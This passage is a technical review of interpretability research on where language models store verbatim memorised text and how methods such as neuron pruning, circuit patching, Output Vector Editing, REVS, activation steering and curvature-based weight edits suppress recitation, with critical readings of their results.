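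| Method | GPT-2 XL: target passage | GPT-2 XL: other passages | Pythia 6.9B: target passage | Pythia 6.9B: other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Zero-Out | 46.1 | 4.8 | Not run | Not run |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

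In Pythia 6.9B, 0.5% of the neurons is about 2,500. Switching off the neurons that Hard Concrete chose made the model get about 28 of the target passage's 48 tokens wrong, and about 7 on average in each of the other passages. Seven wrong tokens are more than enough to spoil an exact recitation, although some passages may have had far more and others none. Perplexity, a measure of a model's uncertainty about each next token, changed by only about 10% on random text.

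Chang and colleagues supplied the correct preceding text at every step, which makes the result easier to interpret than an exact-match score. The model still predicted about 42% of the target's tokens correctly, but it could probably have predicted some of these without memorising the passage. Huang and colleagues' control model did so for about a quarter of its test tokens.

Chang and colleagues say that the two benchmarks rank the methods in the same order, but their figures for Pythia 6.9B do not quite support this. The Activations method found more of the planted neurons than integrated gradients did, yet on the naturally memorised passages it caused less forgetting of the target and more damage to the rest. Finding the neurons that training changed is evidently a different task from finding the neurons that the model needs to recite a passage.

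The pruning methods caused more forgetting than Zero-Out, even though Zero-Out measures each neuron's effect directly, by turning off one neuron at a time. A neuron that has a backup looks unimportant when only that neuron is off. The pruning methods train all the masks together, so they can take such combinations into account.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether the important neurons sit in one layer. In GPT-2 XL, they compared switching off 0.1% of the neurons across 47 layers, about 300 in total, with switching off 300 in a single layer. The single-layer version caused much less forgetting, except in the lowest layer, where it also hurt the other passages. With two of the scoring methods, even switching off 1,500 neurons in one layer generally caused less forgetting than switching off the 300 spread across layers. This is good evidence that no single MLP layer holds the whole passage,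 but weaker evidence that every layer stores a piece, because some of those neurons may only process what others supply.

### Neurons that several passages share

Switching off neurons chosen for one text tended to damage recall of similar texts. When Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that Hard Concrete had chosen for one postal address, GPT-2 XL also lost much of its accuracy on other addresses. Similar interference occurred among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible, and one small set of neurons affected recall of the order of both the zodiac signs and the planets.

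Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods are too imprecise to separate related passages or the model uses the same neurons for them, in which case no method could separate them. They found web pages that quote several famous poems and books together, which might have led the model to learn these texts together.

The planting experiment makes imprecision plausible, since about half of the best methods' choices were wrong even when a correct answer existed. Pruning gives another reason to suspect imprecision, because a mask that keeps one address predictable must also keep the neurons the model needs for any address, such as those that make a postcode likely after a state. Switching these neurons off would damage every address, even though none of them is part of a stored copy. A useful follow-up would exclude the neurons that a method also picks for unmemorised text of the same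 kind, and measure how much forgetting remains.

Other evidence suggests that memorised sequences do share parameters, at least in small models. Eichin and colleagues ranked the internal parameters of Pythia 1B by their influence on 64 memorised sequences together. Zeroing about the top 0.002% stopped the model from reciting almost all of them. Disabling one attention head in the first layer left only 6 of the 64 extractable. That edit also raised perplexity on other text by roughly 28%, which is enough to break some exact matches by itself, but most other heads they tried had little effect on recitation. Using the same search, they found no such head in models with 1.4 billion or more parameters.

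*A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* disabled heads one at a time in several model families. Within one kind of text, largely the same heads mattered most for memorised passages, and a few heads mattered for most kinds. The pattern among neurons is similar and has the same ambiguity, because a head that the model needs for all computer code will also seem important for memorised code.

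### The token at which a recitation starts

Neurons and heads work together, so some researchers look for circuits instead. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Ilya Lasy, Peter Knees and Stefan Woltran searched for circuits behind recitation in GPT-Neo 125M, the model with the head that attends to rare words. About 32,500 connections, or edges, carry outputs between the model's heads and MLP layers.

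Lasy and colleagues started with about 16 million Wikipedia excerpts in the Pile and kept the 4,047 that the model continued perfectly for 50 tokens. They then shortened each prompt to find its divergence point, where the model's continuation suddenly stopped resembling the training text. For example, one article on an athlete mentions the 1936 Summer Olympics and then moves on to its references and categories. When given a prompt that ended just after the mention of the Olympics, the model instead began a new sentence about where the athlete was born.

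At the divergence point, a single token decides whether the model recites. Lasy and colleagues built two sets of paired texts around it, one for starting a recitation and one for continuing it:

| Dataset | First text and the model's next token | Second text and the model's next token |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | "Kim Woon-sung … is a South Korean fencer" → "who" (the training text has a full stop) | "Seong Nak-gun … is a South Korean sprinter" → full stop |
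| Continuing | "Marek … is a Polish weightlifter." → "He" (as in the training text) | "Marek … is a Polish weightlifter who" → "competed" |

In the starting pairs, the first text ends just before the token that would start a recitation. The second is a similar text that the model has not memorised, but for which it happens to predict the same next token. In the continuing pairs, the first text includes the memorised token, and the second replaces it with the model's own prediction.

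### Choosing the edges

Patching 32,500 edges one by one would take too long, so Lasy and colleagues estimated the effects with edge attribution patching. The score for an edge from component u to component v is

score = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · average of ∂L/∂zᵥ

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the two texts, and the gradient measures how quickly a chosen score L changes with the input to v. An edge therefore scores highly if it carries something different in the two texts and the prediction is sensitive to that difference. A single gradient can miss an important edge where L is locally flat, as *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains. Lasy and colleagues averaged the gradient over five points between the two inputs to avoid this.

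They ranked the edges and searched for the smallest number that, when patched with values from the other text, had at least 85% of the effect of patching all of them. They call this share faithfulness. In effect it is

faithfulness = (m − m_start) / (m_target − m_start)

where m is the result after patching the circuit, m_start the result without patching, and m_target the result when every edge carries values from the other text.

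The size of the circuit Lasy and colleagues found depended heavily on what they measured. To start a recitation, 141 edges (0.43%) were enough when they measured the memorised token's lead over its rival, but the smallest circuit had 1,923 edges when they measured the memorised token's own score. To continue one, 14 edges were enough when they measured accuracy, though they were suspicious of so small a circuit.

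Randomly chosen edges had almost no effect, but they are easy to outperform. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all 75 circuits outperformed every one of 100 random sets of the same size.

### Starting and continuing

The 141-edge starting circuit worked well on the continuing pairs. When Lasy and colleagues patched it with values from the text that had left the memorised path, accuracy on the memorised token fell from 97.4% to 12.9%, close to the 13.3% from patching every edge. However, in at least a quarter of cases the patched model predicted neither the memorised token nor the expected alternative.

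Patching in the other direction, to test recovery, raised accuracy on the memorised token from 13.3% to 68.9%, still well below the 97.4% in the undisturbed recitation. Lasy and colleagues report a faithfulness of 0.99 for this test because they scored the disappearance of the rival token. Scoring the memorised token instead would give 0.66. A larger circuit of 332 edges raised accuracy to 88.0%.

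The circuits for continuing a recitation did worse on the starting pairs. The 14-edge circuit had a faithfulness of 0.41, and the best one, which also has 141 edges, had 0.73. Lasy and colleagues conclude that circuits for starting a recitation can also continue it, but circuits for continuing one cannot start it. The asymmetry is clear in their data, but "cannot" is too strong when the best circuit scored 0.73.

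The design of the pairs may explain this result. The two texts that the model continues differ only in their last token, so its internal values are identical at every earlier position. Patching can therefore change only the effects of the last token. When the text ends in "weightlifter." and a circuit carries values from "weightlifter who", the later layers receive information about the wrong last token, and the model continues as if "who" were there. A few edges may be enough to cause this, whether or not the model has memorised the text.

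The starting pairs differ in names, sports and often several other words, so switching the prediction requires more information from more positions. A circuit chosen on these harder pairs could easily work on the simpler ones, but not vice versa, even if the model had no separate mechanisms for starting and continuing memorised text. Running the circuits on similar pairs of unmemorised text would show whether this explains the result, but Lasy and colleagues do not report such a control.

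Another problem with the starting pairs is that the values that make the model predict the full stop come from a text it has not memorised, so they can't contain the memorised passage. They may only make the model end a short biographical sentence there. Many of the examples are stubs about athletes, in which choosing between a full stop and "who" is partly a choice between two common sentence patterns. That choice can determine whether the model recites, but the components responsible for it need not be involved in memory.

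### Other kinds of text

Lasy and colleagues tried the circuits on continuing pairs from computer code, emails and web pages. For the 141-edge starting circuit, accuracy on the memorised token was:

| Text | Reciting | After disruption | Off the memorised path | After recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 97.4% | 12.9% | 13.3% | 68.9% |
| GitHub code | 77.6% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 50.0% |
| Enron emails | 86.4% | 3.3% | 19.6% | 51.5% |
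| Common Crawl web pages | 90.5% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 47.4% |

Disruption transferred almost completely, but recovery transferred only partly. The 14-edge continuing circuit was much worse at recovery, raising accuracy on Common Crawl from 5.2% to 23.8%. The 23.8% comes from the paper's main text and is correct. The appendix instead gives 8.15%, which the results table lists as the accuracy on the rival token.

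Lasy and colleagues infer that inducing memorisation depends more on the kind of text than preventing it does. The 141-edge circuit recovered 66% of the lost accuracy on Wikipedia and 48–59% on the other three kinds of text. Changing the text therefore made a moderate difference, but much of the shortfall was already present on Wikipedia.

Successful disruption is also less specific to memorisation than it appears. After the 14-edge circuit disrupted recitation on Common Crawl, the model predicted the memorised token 4.5% of the time, the expected alternative 18.0% of the time, and some other token in more than three-quarters of cases. Predictions are easy to disrupt on any text, whether or not it is memorised. Lasy and colleagues likewise suggest that preventing recitation may work by promoting other tokens without targeting memorisation.

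### Replacing the paired text with zeros or averages

Patching with a specially matched text is useful in an experiment, but a lasting change to the model would have to use fixed values, because every new prompt would otherwise need its own matched text. When Lasy and colleagues used zeros or averages instead of the paired values, the continuing circuit's accuracy on both the memorised and the rival token fell to 0.15% or less, so the model no longer predicted either sensibly. The starting circuit kept part of its effect in one direction, with the memorised token leading its rival by 1.0 to 2.4 points instead of 4.1.

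Lasy and colleagues expected this, since zeros and averages can put a network into states that never occur in normal use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a component. The description of the experiment also does not make clear whether the fixed values replaced the circuit's edges or all the others. If they replaced all the others, a 14-edge circuit had almost no chance of working.

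This sensitivity to the testing method also appears outside memorisation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a well-known circuit that helps a model work out who receives an object in a sentence, and which had originally been reported to score 87% for faithfulness. Testing the circuit's edges instead of its components, at specific token positions, gave a median well over 100%. A faithfulness score therefore depends on both the circuit and the test, and the 97% to 13% result holds only for paired patching.

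### A compact trigger and spread-out storage

Lasy and colleagues propose that memorisation consists of a compact trigger, which determines when the model uses memorised text, and storage spread more widely through the network. On this view, they found the trigger, and Stoehr and colleagues found signs of the storage. Lasy and colleagues suggest that safeguards might work better if they targeted the trigger.

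Lasy and colleagues offer this partly to resolve a contradiction with Stoehr and colleagues, who found memorised text hard to corrupt. The two findings probably don't conflict, because Stoehr and colleagues compared memorised paragraphs with unmemorised ones, whereas Lasy and colleagues compared stopping a recitation with inducing one.

The idea does fit several other results. A trigger shared by many passages would explain why disabling one head stops Pythia 1B from reproducing nearly all the sequences tested, and storage in many layers would explain why switching off neurons in one layer has a limited effect. Larger Pythia models have no single decisive head, which is evidence against a compact trigger in those models, although they could have several copies of it.

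Disrupting part of a model does not by itself show whether that part stores content or selects it. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) studied a model with a built-in memory, in which the stored content and the routing that selects it are separate by design. Zeroing either one reduced recall of facts to nearly zero. In an ordinary transformer, where the two are not labelled, these failures would look the same.

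The divergence point may also have a simpler explanation. The prompts there are one token short of a recitation, so supplying that token will start one, whether the model produces it or a user types it. The "trigger" may then be ordinary competition between two likely next tokens, with the memorised text following if its token wins. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' view that recitation relies largely on the same mechanisms as other text.

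Scoring longer stretches would help to decide between these accounts. An experimenter could keep the supposed trigger disabled, give the model the prompt and the first ten tokens of the memorised continuation, and let it generate the next 40. If it recited them correctly, the text would still be in the weights and the disabled part would have been needed only to start the recitation. If it failed but still predicted ordinary text well, the disabled part would be needed throughout. Lasy and colleagues scored only the next token, so their results cannot show which would happen. If a safeguard removed only a trigger, the passage would still be stored, and any prompt that could elicit it without the trigger would still work.

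## Suppressing a passage at one position or at several

A developer who knows which passage to remove can edit the model to lower the probability of one token in the memorised continuation, hoping that the rest won't follow. Sometimes the rest follows anyway. When Stoehr and colleagues changed one word of a newsletter prompt, GPT-Neo 125M got the start of the sign-up text wrong and then went back to reciting it. If models often return to a passage like this, the developer has to target several tokens.

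In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) compared suppressing a passage at one position with suppressing it at several, mainly on OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data. Their method, Output Vector Editing, makes small sets of weight changes, each aimed at one token of the continuation. The method uses the token's position only to choose what to change, and the new weights can then affect the model at any position in any text.

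### Turning neurons against a token

Suppose a model has memorised "The heron counts seven lamps" and the edit is aimed at "seven". The method runs the model on "The heron counts" and works at the last position:

1. Score each MLP layer by how much it contributes to the residual stream, and keep at most five layers, all with scores above 0.2.
2. Score the neurons in those layers in a similar way and take the top five in each. Then discard some of them with a filter based on the 50 tokens that a neuron promotes most and the 50 it demotes most.
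3. Change the output vectors of the remaining neurons so that they lower the score of "seven".

"Output vector" is another name for a neuron's value vector. If a neuron has activity a and output vector v, its direct contribution to the score of token t is

a (u · v)

where u is the vector that the model uses to turn the final residual stream into a score for t. The method tries to replace a positive contribution with one 20 times as large in the opposite direction, without changing what the neuron contributes to any other token's score.

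No output vector can meet these demands exactly. In OLMo-7B it has 4,096 entries, and there are about 50,000 demands, one for each token in the vocabulary. The method therefore takes the least-squares solution, which has the smallest total squared error. This achieves only a fraction c of the requested change for the target token. Going from 1 to −20 is a change of 21, so the edit multiplies a positive contribution by

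1 − 21c

For a neuron that adds 2 points to the score of "seven", this gives:

| c | Contribution after the edit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.16 (58% of the original) | The neuron still promotes "seven" |
| 0.048 | About 0 | The neuron has almost no direct effect |
| 0.2 | −6.4 | The neuron works strongly against "seven" |

In theory, c depends only on the token and on the vectors u for the whole vocabulary. It is low for tokens whose scores are hard to change without changing other tokens' scores. Hakimi and colleagues checked its effect on 585 passages they had edited at one position. All 28 passages with a median c below 0.05 remained recoverable, compared with 43% of the 256 passages with a median of at least 0.2. The formula predicts this pattern, although the groups also differ in their words and contexts.

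Rarer tokens tend to have a lower c, with a rank correlation of −0.84. Huang and colleagues' account suggests that rare words are often the ones a model has to recall. If so, the method may be weakest where the model relies most on memory. Hase and colleagues had found a similar mismatch between tracing facts and editing them.

### Passages that only look memorised

To find passages to remove, Hakimi and colleagues searched 10 million sentences from OLMo-7B's training data. They first used teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, so a single run checks a whole sentence. This found 6,831 stretches of 20 tokens where the model's predictions scored above 0.5 on BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 1.

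They then gave the model only the prompt and let it generate freely. Of the 6,831 candidates, 634 (9.3%) reached a BLEU score of 0.75, and the model reproduced 336 of those exactly. The median candidate had only two correct tokens before the first mistake. The stricter threshold explains some of the drop, but not most of it. The median BLEU score in free generation was 0.148, so over half of the candidates would have failed the original threshold too.

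Tests of edits that write new text into a model have the same problem. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) reports that every method it tested scored lower when the model generated freely than when it received the correct preceding tokens. In a removal test, supplying the correct tokens biases the result the other way, because it returns the model to the memorised passage after each mistake. This makes the edit look less effective than it would to a user.

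Hakimi and colleagues measured success by free generation, with 21 attempts per passage. One attempt used greedy decoding, 15 used random sampling, and five came from beam search, which follows the five most probable continuations in parallel. A passage counted as recoverable if any attempt had a BLEU score of at least 0.75. Passages that the method could not edit stayed in the total.

### Results on OLMo-7B

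The main competing method was REVS, which Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov (2025) designed to remove sensitive data such as personal details. It selects neurons relevant to a token and edits them until the token falls far down the list of tokens each neuron promotes. The original version targets two rare tokens in a sensitive text. Hakimi and colleagues used it to target only one, the first token of the continuation that was not a function word, punctuation mark or single letter. Their own one-position edits targeted the same token.

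| Method | Positions | Average updates per passage | Recoverable by greedy decoding | Recoverable in 21 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output Vector Editing | One | 2.81 | 41.01% | 63.56% |
| Output Vector Editing, up to 5 updates | Several | 4.99 | 14.51% | 24.45% |
| Output Vector Editing, up to 20 updates | Several | 19.41 | 1.10% | 2.05% |
| REVS | One | 376.01 | 12.62% | 32.02% |

An update is one change to one neuron's output vector. Editing at several positions with up to five updates left fewer passages recoverable than REVS did with 376 updates.

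REVS would have scored slightly better under greedy decoding alone. Its edits often changed the most probable continuation but left the memorised one among the next most probable. When Hakimi and colleagues increased the number of attempts to 76 on a sample of 100 passages, recovery rose from 28% to 42% for REVS and from 25% to 29% for the five-update version. In one example, from another version of the one-position edit, the model was prompted with a passage from Milton's *Paradise Lost* and stopped immediately under greedy decoding, but beam search recovered all 20 tokens.

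### More positions, or better updates

The fall from 63.56% to 24.45% can't be due to the number of positions alone, because the several-position version also made almost twice as many updates and used a different rule for selecting positions. The rule gave priority to positions where the expected suppression was largest relative to the size of the weight change.

Hakimi and colleagues tested the choice of position separately. In this comparison, every edit used one position and at most five updates:

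| Position chosen | Average updates | Recoverable | Recoverable word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| First eligible token | 2.61 | 63.72% | 31.07% |
| Rarest token | 2.35 | 80.76% | 46.06% |
| Token predicted to be easiest to suppress | 2.93 | 50.00% | 5.21% |

Choosing a better single position thus accounts for about 14 of the 39 points. The other 25 or so come from the additional positions and the additional updates together, and no experiment in the paper separates the two. Suppression at the best single position took about three updates on average. If the several-position version made a similar number at each position, five updates would cover only about two positions. A cleaner test would relax the filter on neurons to allow five updates at one position, then compare the result with five updates spread over several.

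The scoring also favours editing more than one position. If the model gets 19 of the 20 tokens right, with the mistake in the middle, its BLEU score is about 0.86 and the passage counts as recoverable. If it gets 18 right, with two well-separated mistakes in the middle, the score is about 0.71 and the passage counts as suppressed. The best one-position edit left half of the passages recoverable but only 5% recoverable word for word, so many outputs must have been near-copies. Blocking a second word would have been enough for these passages to count as suppressed, even if the model could still reproduce the rest.

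The location of the updates makes near-copies of the passage likely. With up to five updates, 91% of the updates were in the last eight of OLMo-7B's 32 layers, and 44% were in the last layer. Like a last-layer patch, an update in the last layer directly affects only the next token. The model may then choose a different word and return to the passage. Blocking several words makes it harder for the model to return, wherever the passage is stored.

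REVS can suppress many passages by targeting one position in each, if it makes many updates. Its updates were spread more evenly through the network, with 48% in the last eight layers. When Hakimi and colleagues applied only the first five or twenty, every passage remained recoverable. But REVS works through the layers in order, so these updates were probably all in the earliest layers. The result doesn't show how well REVS would do with a few well-chosen updates.

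### Comparison with switching neurons off

Zeroing the output vectors selected for one position left 86.91% of passages recoverable, and zeroing those selected for several positions left 71.92%. Zeroing removes a neuron's contribution to the memorised token's score, but other components may contribute enough to keep the token ranked first. Output Vector Editing can make the same neuron lower the token's score, which partly explains its advantage over zeroing.

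Applying the suppression rule to random neurons left at least 99.8% of passages recoverable. However, the rule changes each neuron in proportion to its existing contribution to the target token, so it barely changes most random neurons, which contribute little. A stricter control would change random neurons as much as the selected ones.

Hakimi and colleagues found little sign of a fixed group of passages that editing could not suppress. They compared REVS with three versions of their own method, one that suppresses the target token, one that promotes a substitute and one that promotes an end-of-text marker. At least one of the four methods worked for 97% of the passages. The other 19 passages resisted all four, but the twenty-update version suppressed 17 of them. That version left 13 passages recoverable, 11 of which at least one of the four methods had suppressed. Much of the end-of-text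 version's success came from stopping early, which it did for 90% of passages.

### Damage to the same words elsewhere

An edit that makes neurons suppress "seven" in one passage can also suppress it in other texts. Hakimi and colleagues tested this on sentences where the unedited model correctly predicted one of the targeted tokens. Editing at one position made 7.11% of these predictions wrong, compared with 4.06% for REVS. Editing at several positions made 19.31% wrong with up to five updates and 53.34% with up to twenty. In one extreme example, the edited model could no longer produce "de" after "Mishcon" in the name of a law firm.

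The test included every token that any of the compared methods had targeted for the passage. REVS and one-position editing each targeted only one token, so most of the test sentences may have involved tokens they had not tried to suppress. Editing more tokens causes more total damage, but the percentages don't show whether it causes more damage per token.

After a single five-update edit, accuracy on three general benchmark tasks changed by less than 0.4 percentage points. A removal method can look precise on such tests and still make a model much worse at using particular words.

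The damage also built up when Hakimi and colleagues removed one passage after another without restoring the original weights. They repeated the experiment with the same 100 passages in three different orders. The table gives the average rise in perplexity on ordinary text, from 16.59 before editing:

| Passages edited | Up to 5 updates each | Up to 20 updates each | REVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.006 |
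| 50 | 1.30 | 3.21 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 52.88 | 255.17 | 2.10 |

After suppressing 100 passages, the five-update version had raised perplexity by between 1.51 and 107.65, depending on the order. Only 3.7% of the passages remained recoverable, compared with 26% for REVS, but general damage to the model may explain part of that difference.

Output Vector Editing makes a few large updates and REVS makes hundreds of small ones, but Output Vector Editing changes the model more overall. After 100 passages, the total change to the weights, measured as a distance, was 13.8 for the five-update version of Output Vector Editing and 3.3 for REVS.

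### Why the advantage does not transfer

REVS left fewer passages recoverable than either several-position version on three other models, using the settings from OLMo-7B. The table also shows the average c over all tokens. For a least-squares solution of this kind, this average equals the number of entries in the residual stream divided by the vocabulary size.

| Model | Average c | One position | Up to 5 updates | Up to 20 updates | REVS |
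|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.081 | 63.56% | 24.45% | 2.05% | 32.02% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.128 | 82.33% | 57.67% | 18.00% | 14.00% |
| OLMo-1B | 0.041 | 98.54% | 90.24% | 84.39% | 36.10% |
| SmolLM-360M | 0.020 | 92.67% | 72.67% | 65.33% | 14.00% |

The method may do so badly on the two small models because their average c is below 0.048, so for a typical token the edit weakens a neuron's contribution without reversing it. A larger vocabulary relative to the residual stream makes the target token harder to isolate. At one position, the method also found neurons to edit for only 57% of the passages in OLMo-1B and 53% in SmolLM-360M.

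This can't explain the result on Llama 2 7B, where the average c is higher than in OLMo-7B. On that model, REVS left four percentage points fewer of the passages recoverable than the twenty-update version did, but it also more than doubled perplexity on ordinary text, which the twenty-update version hardly changed.

On the small models, REVS suppressed most passages by editing a single position, without much damage to general performance. Suppression therefore does not require editing several positions. Doing so helps most when each edit blocks little more than one word.

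### Finding the tokens that stand out

An editor could also look for the positions where memorisation affects the predictions most. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, do this by comparing the model with a reference model that has had less exposure to the text. For each token x_t, they calculate

ω_t = log p_model(x_t) − log p_reference(x_t)

where both models receive the correct preceding tokens. If the model gives "thank" a probability of 0.90 and the reference gives it 0.01, ω is 4.5. If they give the next word, "you", probabilities of 0.99 and 0.90, ω is only 0.1. The reference has the same role as Huang and colleagues' control model.

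A high ω distinguishes memorisation from ordinary learning only if the reference model is a competent language model. For Pythia 2.8B, Zhang and colleagues used a checkpoint from step 2,000 of 143,000, which must be worse at predicting text in general, so a high ω may reflect ordinary learning. In a controlled comparison, though, the score perfectly separated sequences the model had trained on from others when the reference was a matching model that had not trained on those sequences. When the reference was a noisy copy of the model itself, the score did little better than chance.

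Zhang and colleagues measured ω at 1.72 million positions in twelve settings. The 10% of positions with the highest values accounted for between 30% and 89% of the total positive signal. The lower figure is unremarkable, because the top 10% would account for 33% if every position were positive and the values followed a simple exponential distribution. If only half of the positions were positive, the top 10% of all positions would account for 52%. The settings near 89% are better evidence that a few tokens matter far more than the rest.

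In a Qwen3 model fine-tuned on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, runs of positive values averaged 1.64 tokens, and 60.8% of them were a single token long. Independent random placement would produce almost exactly these two figures if 39% of positions were positive, so the figures are consistent with the model recalling some words and predicting the others, but they don't show that it does. Zhang and colleagues note that the run lengths are not the lengths of memorised spans.

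### Correcting the model as it generates

Their method, Gated Subspace Steering, leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the residual stream at one layer while the model generates. In the version used on Pythia, the correction is

h′ = h − β max(u · h − ε, 0) v / (u · v)

Here h is the residual stream at the current position, u is a direction that detects the signal, v is the direction of the correction, and β is its strength. The method applies the correction only when u · h exceeds the threshold ε, which is set so that about 10% of positions in a calibration text exceed it. If u · v is below 0.001, the method uses 0.001 instead. Zhang and colleagues derive u and v from the model's activations and gradients by contrasting high-signal positions with low-signal ones. They use the same two directions for all passages.

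| Model | Sequences recited before | Sequences recited after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 52.87% | 6.93% | 21.75 | 28.26 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 89.31% | 6.96% | 19.46 | 29.15 |

Gated Subspace Steering suppresses recitation strongly, but on Pythia 6.9B it raised perplexity on ordinary text by half. Switching off neurons chosen by the Slimming and Activations methods removed less of the recitation, reducing it to 33% and 30% respectively, but did not raise perplexity.

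The trade-off was worse in some models that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned on the text to be suppressed. For medical texts in Qwen2.5-7B, a strong setting reduced recitation from 91% to 3%, but perplexity on comparison texts rose from 1.1 to 20.9. The results also depended on the number of copies in the training data. With three copies of each invented customer record, the method reduced full extraction from 77% to 1%, but accuracy on maths problems fell from 61% to 22%. With eight copies, the same strength left 84% of the records extractable.

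The gate is also not very specific to memorised text. On Pythia 2.8B, it opened at least once in 97% of memorised sequences and in 78% of ordinary ones. On Qwen2.5-7B with maths problems, it opened in every sequence, memorised or ordinary.

### Choosing positions or correcting everywhere

In experiments by Zhang and colleagues on a small language model trained to memorise noisy text, the method stopped all recitation whether it corrected selected positions or every position. The only benefit of correcting selected positions was less damage, with perplexity 2.4 to 4.1 points lower than when the method corrected every position.

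Two gates were tested on Pythia 2.8B and intervened at similar rates. One opened only when two consecutive positions exceeded its threshold, and it reduced recitation by 49.0 percentage points. The other needed only one position to exceed a higher threshold, and it reduced recitation by 45.4 points. Both changed about 3.3% of the correct tokens in ordinary text. Choosing positions better therefore helped slightly at a fixed amount of intervention. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, requiring two consecutive positions lost about two-thirds of the suppression, so the rule is not generally better.

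In another test, Zhang and colleagues let the gate open for corrections only at positions they already knew to be verbatim. Recitation was almost as low as with the unrestricted gate, at 9.7% of sequences compared with 8.5%, and perplexity was 22.38 rather than 24.69. Most of the harm to ordinary text thus came from unnecessary corrections. A deployed system would not know in advance which positions were verbatim.

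With the gate kept closed at numbers, names and function words, the model recited 9.9% of sequences, so none of these kinds of word was essential to the suppression. This is unsurprising, because one wrong token anywhere prevents an exact match. The result doesn't identify any positions that store the passage.

The output can also remain close to the original passage. At a low strength, Gated Subspace Steering reduced exact recitation on Pythia 2.8B from 53.5% to 24.8%, but the share of outputs that were very similar in meaning without being exact rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Higher strengths reduced both measures. At the highest strength tested, exact recitation fell to 4.6%, but almost 20% of outputs were still very similar.

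## Removing memorised text in bulk

The edits described so far need a list of passages to suppress. A developer without such a list could try to make a model recite less memorised text overall. Several groups have done this by removing parts of a network that matter little for ordinary prediction, without first finding where any passage is stored.

### Directions that few texts use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, sorted the contents of MLP weights by loss curvature. Suppose someone moves a trained model's weights a small distance δ in some direction, meaning a fixed combination of changes to many weights. The prediction error on a text that the model has learned well then rises by about

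½ κ δ²

where κ is the curvature in that direction. If κ is high, a small change ruins the prediction. If κ is near zero, the direction is flat and the change hardly matters.

Merullo and colleagues removed the directions with low curvature, although earlier studies had found unusually high curvature for memorised examples, because they averaged the curvature over many texts. Suppose each of 1,000 passages has a curvature of 500 in a direction of its own, and all of them have a curvature of 5 in a direction that encodes a grammatical rule. The average curvature is then 500/1,000, or 0.5, in each passage's own direction and 5 in the shared direction. Directions that serve a single passage therefore rank lowest.

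To estimate the averages, they ran about 20 million tokens of training text through OLMo-2 7B, an open model with 32 layers. For each MLP matrix W, they recorded the vectors going in and the gradients at the output. From these they derived a set of input directions v and output directions u, and wrote the matrix as a sum of pieces:

W = Σ c_ij u_i v_jᵀ

Each piece takes the part of the input along v_j and adds a multiple of u_i to the output. Its estimated curvature is the average squared size of the inputs along v_j times the average squared size of the gradients along u_i. Merullo and colleagues kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total curvature, and deleted the rest. With five pieces of curvature 50, 20, 15, 10 and 5, they would keep the first two and delete the other three.

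They did this to two of the three matrices in the MLP of each of layers 23, 24 and 25. The ranking needs no examples of memorised text, but they used such examples to choose the layers, trying many combinations and measuring how much the model still recited.

In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on networks small enough to compute each layer's curvature matrix exactly. They trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, which it could only memorise. When they kept just the top 45 or so directions in the first layer, accuracy stayed near its maximum on photographs but was below 30% on the noise images. In the last layer, no cut-off separated the photographs from the noise images.

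In a second experiment, they gave 10% of the photographs wrong labels. In some layers, the method separated memorised labels from real learning much better when they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images. Merullo and colleagues measured curvature on general training text, which presumably included memorised passages, so a sample without those passages might improve their edit.

### What disappears along with the recitation

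Merullo and colleagues collected 1,000 memorised passages from the training data, each with a prompt of 64 tokens and a continuation of 48. They used half of the passages to choose the layers and to train a competing method, Balanced Subnet, which uses examples of memorised text to learn which MLP weights to switch off. They report that the two methods suppressed recitation about equally well on that half. The table shows results for the other half and for 512 historical quotes that neither method had used.

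| OLMo-2 7B | Passages recited (48 tokens) | Quotes completed (8 tokens) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Balanced Subnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Singular-value edit | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The curvature edit thus also worked on a different kind of text, while Balanced Subnet mostly did not. The 16.1% is higher than the 3.4% at least partly because a quote needs only eight correct tokens.

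The singular-value edit ranks the pieces of a matrix by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, which requires no text. On the larger model, removing the weakest pieces from layer 21 alone worked about as well as the curvature edit in three later layers, even though the two edits use different rankings. On the 1-billion-parameter version, the curvature edit was better on quotes, leaving 27.7% compared with 39.6% for the singular-value edit.

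The edit was less kind to some of the model's other abilities:

| Task | Before | Curvature edit | Balanced Subnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true/false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 75.6% |
| Trivia, with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Trivia, from memory | 78.0% | 64.8% | 76.6% |
| School maths problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 61.0% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |

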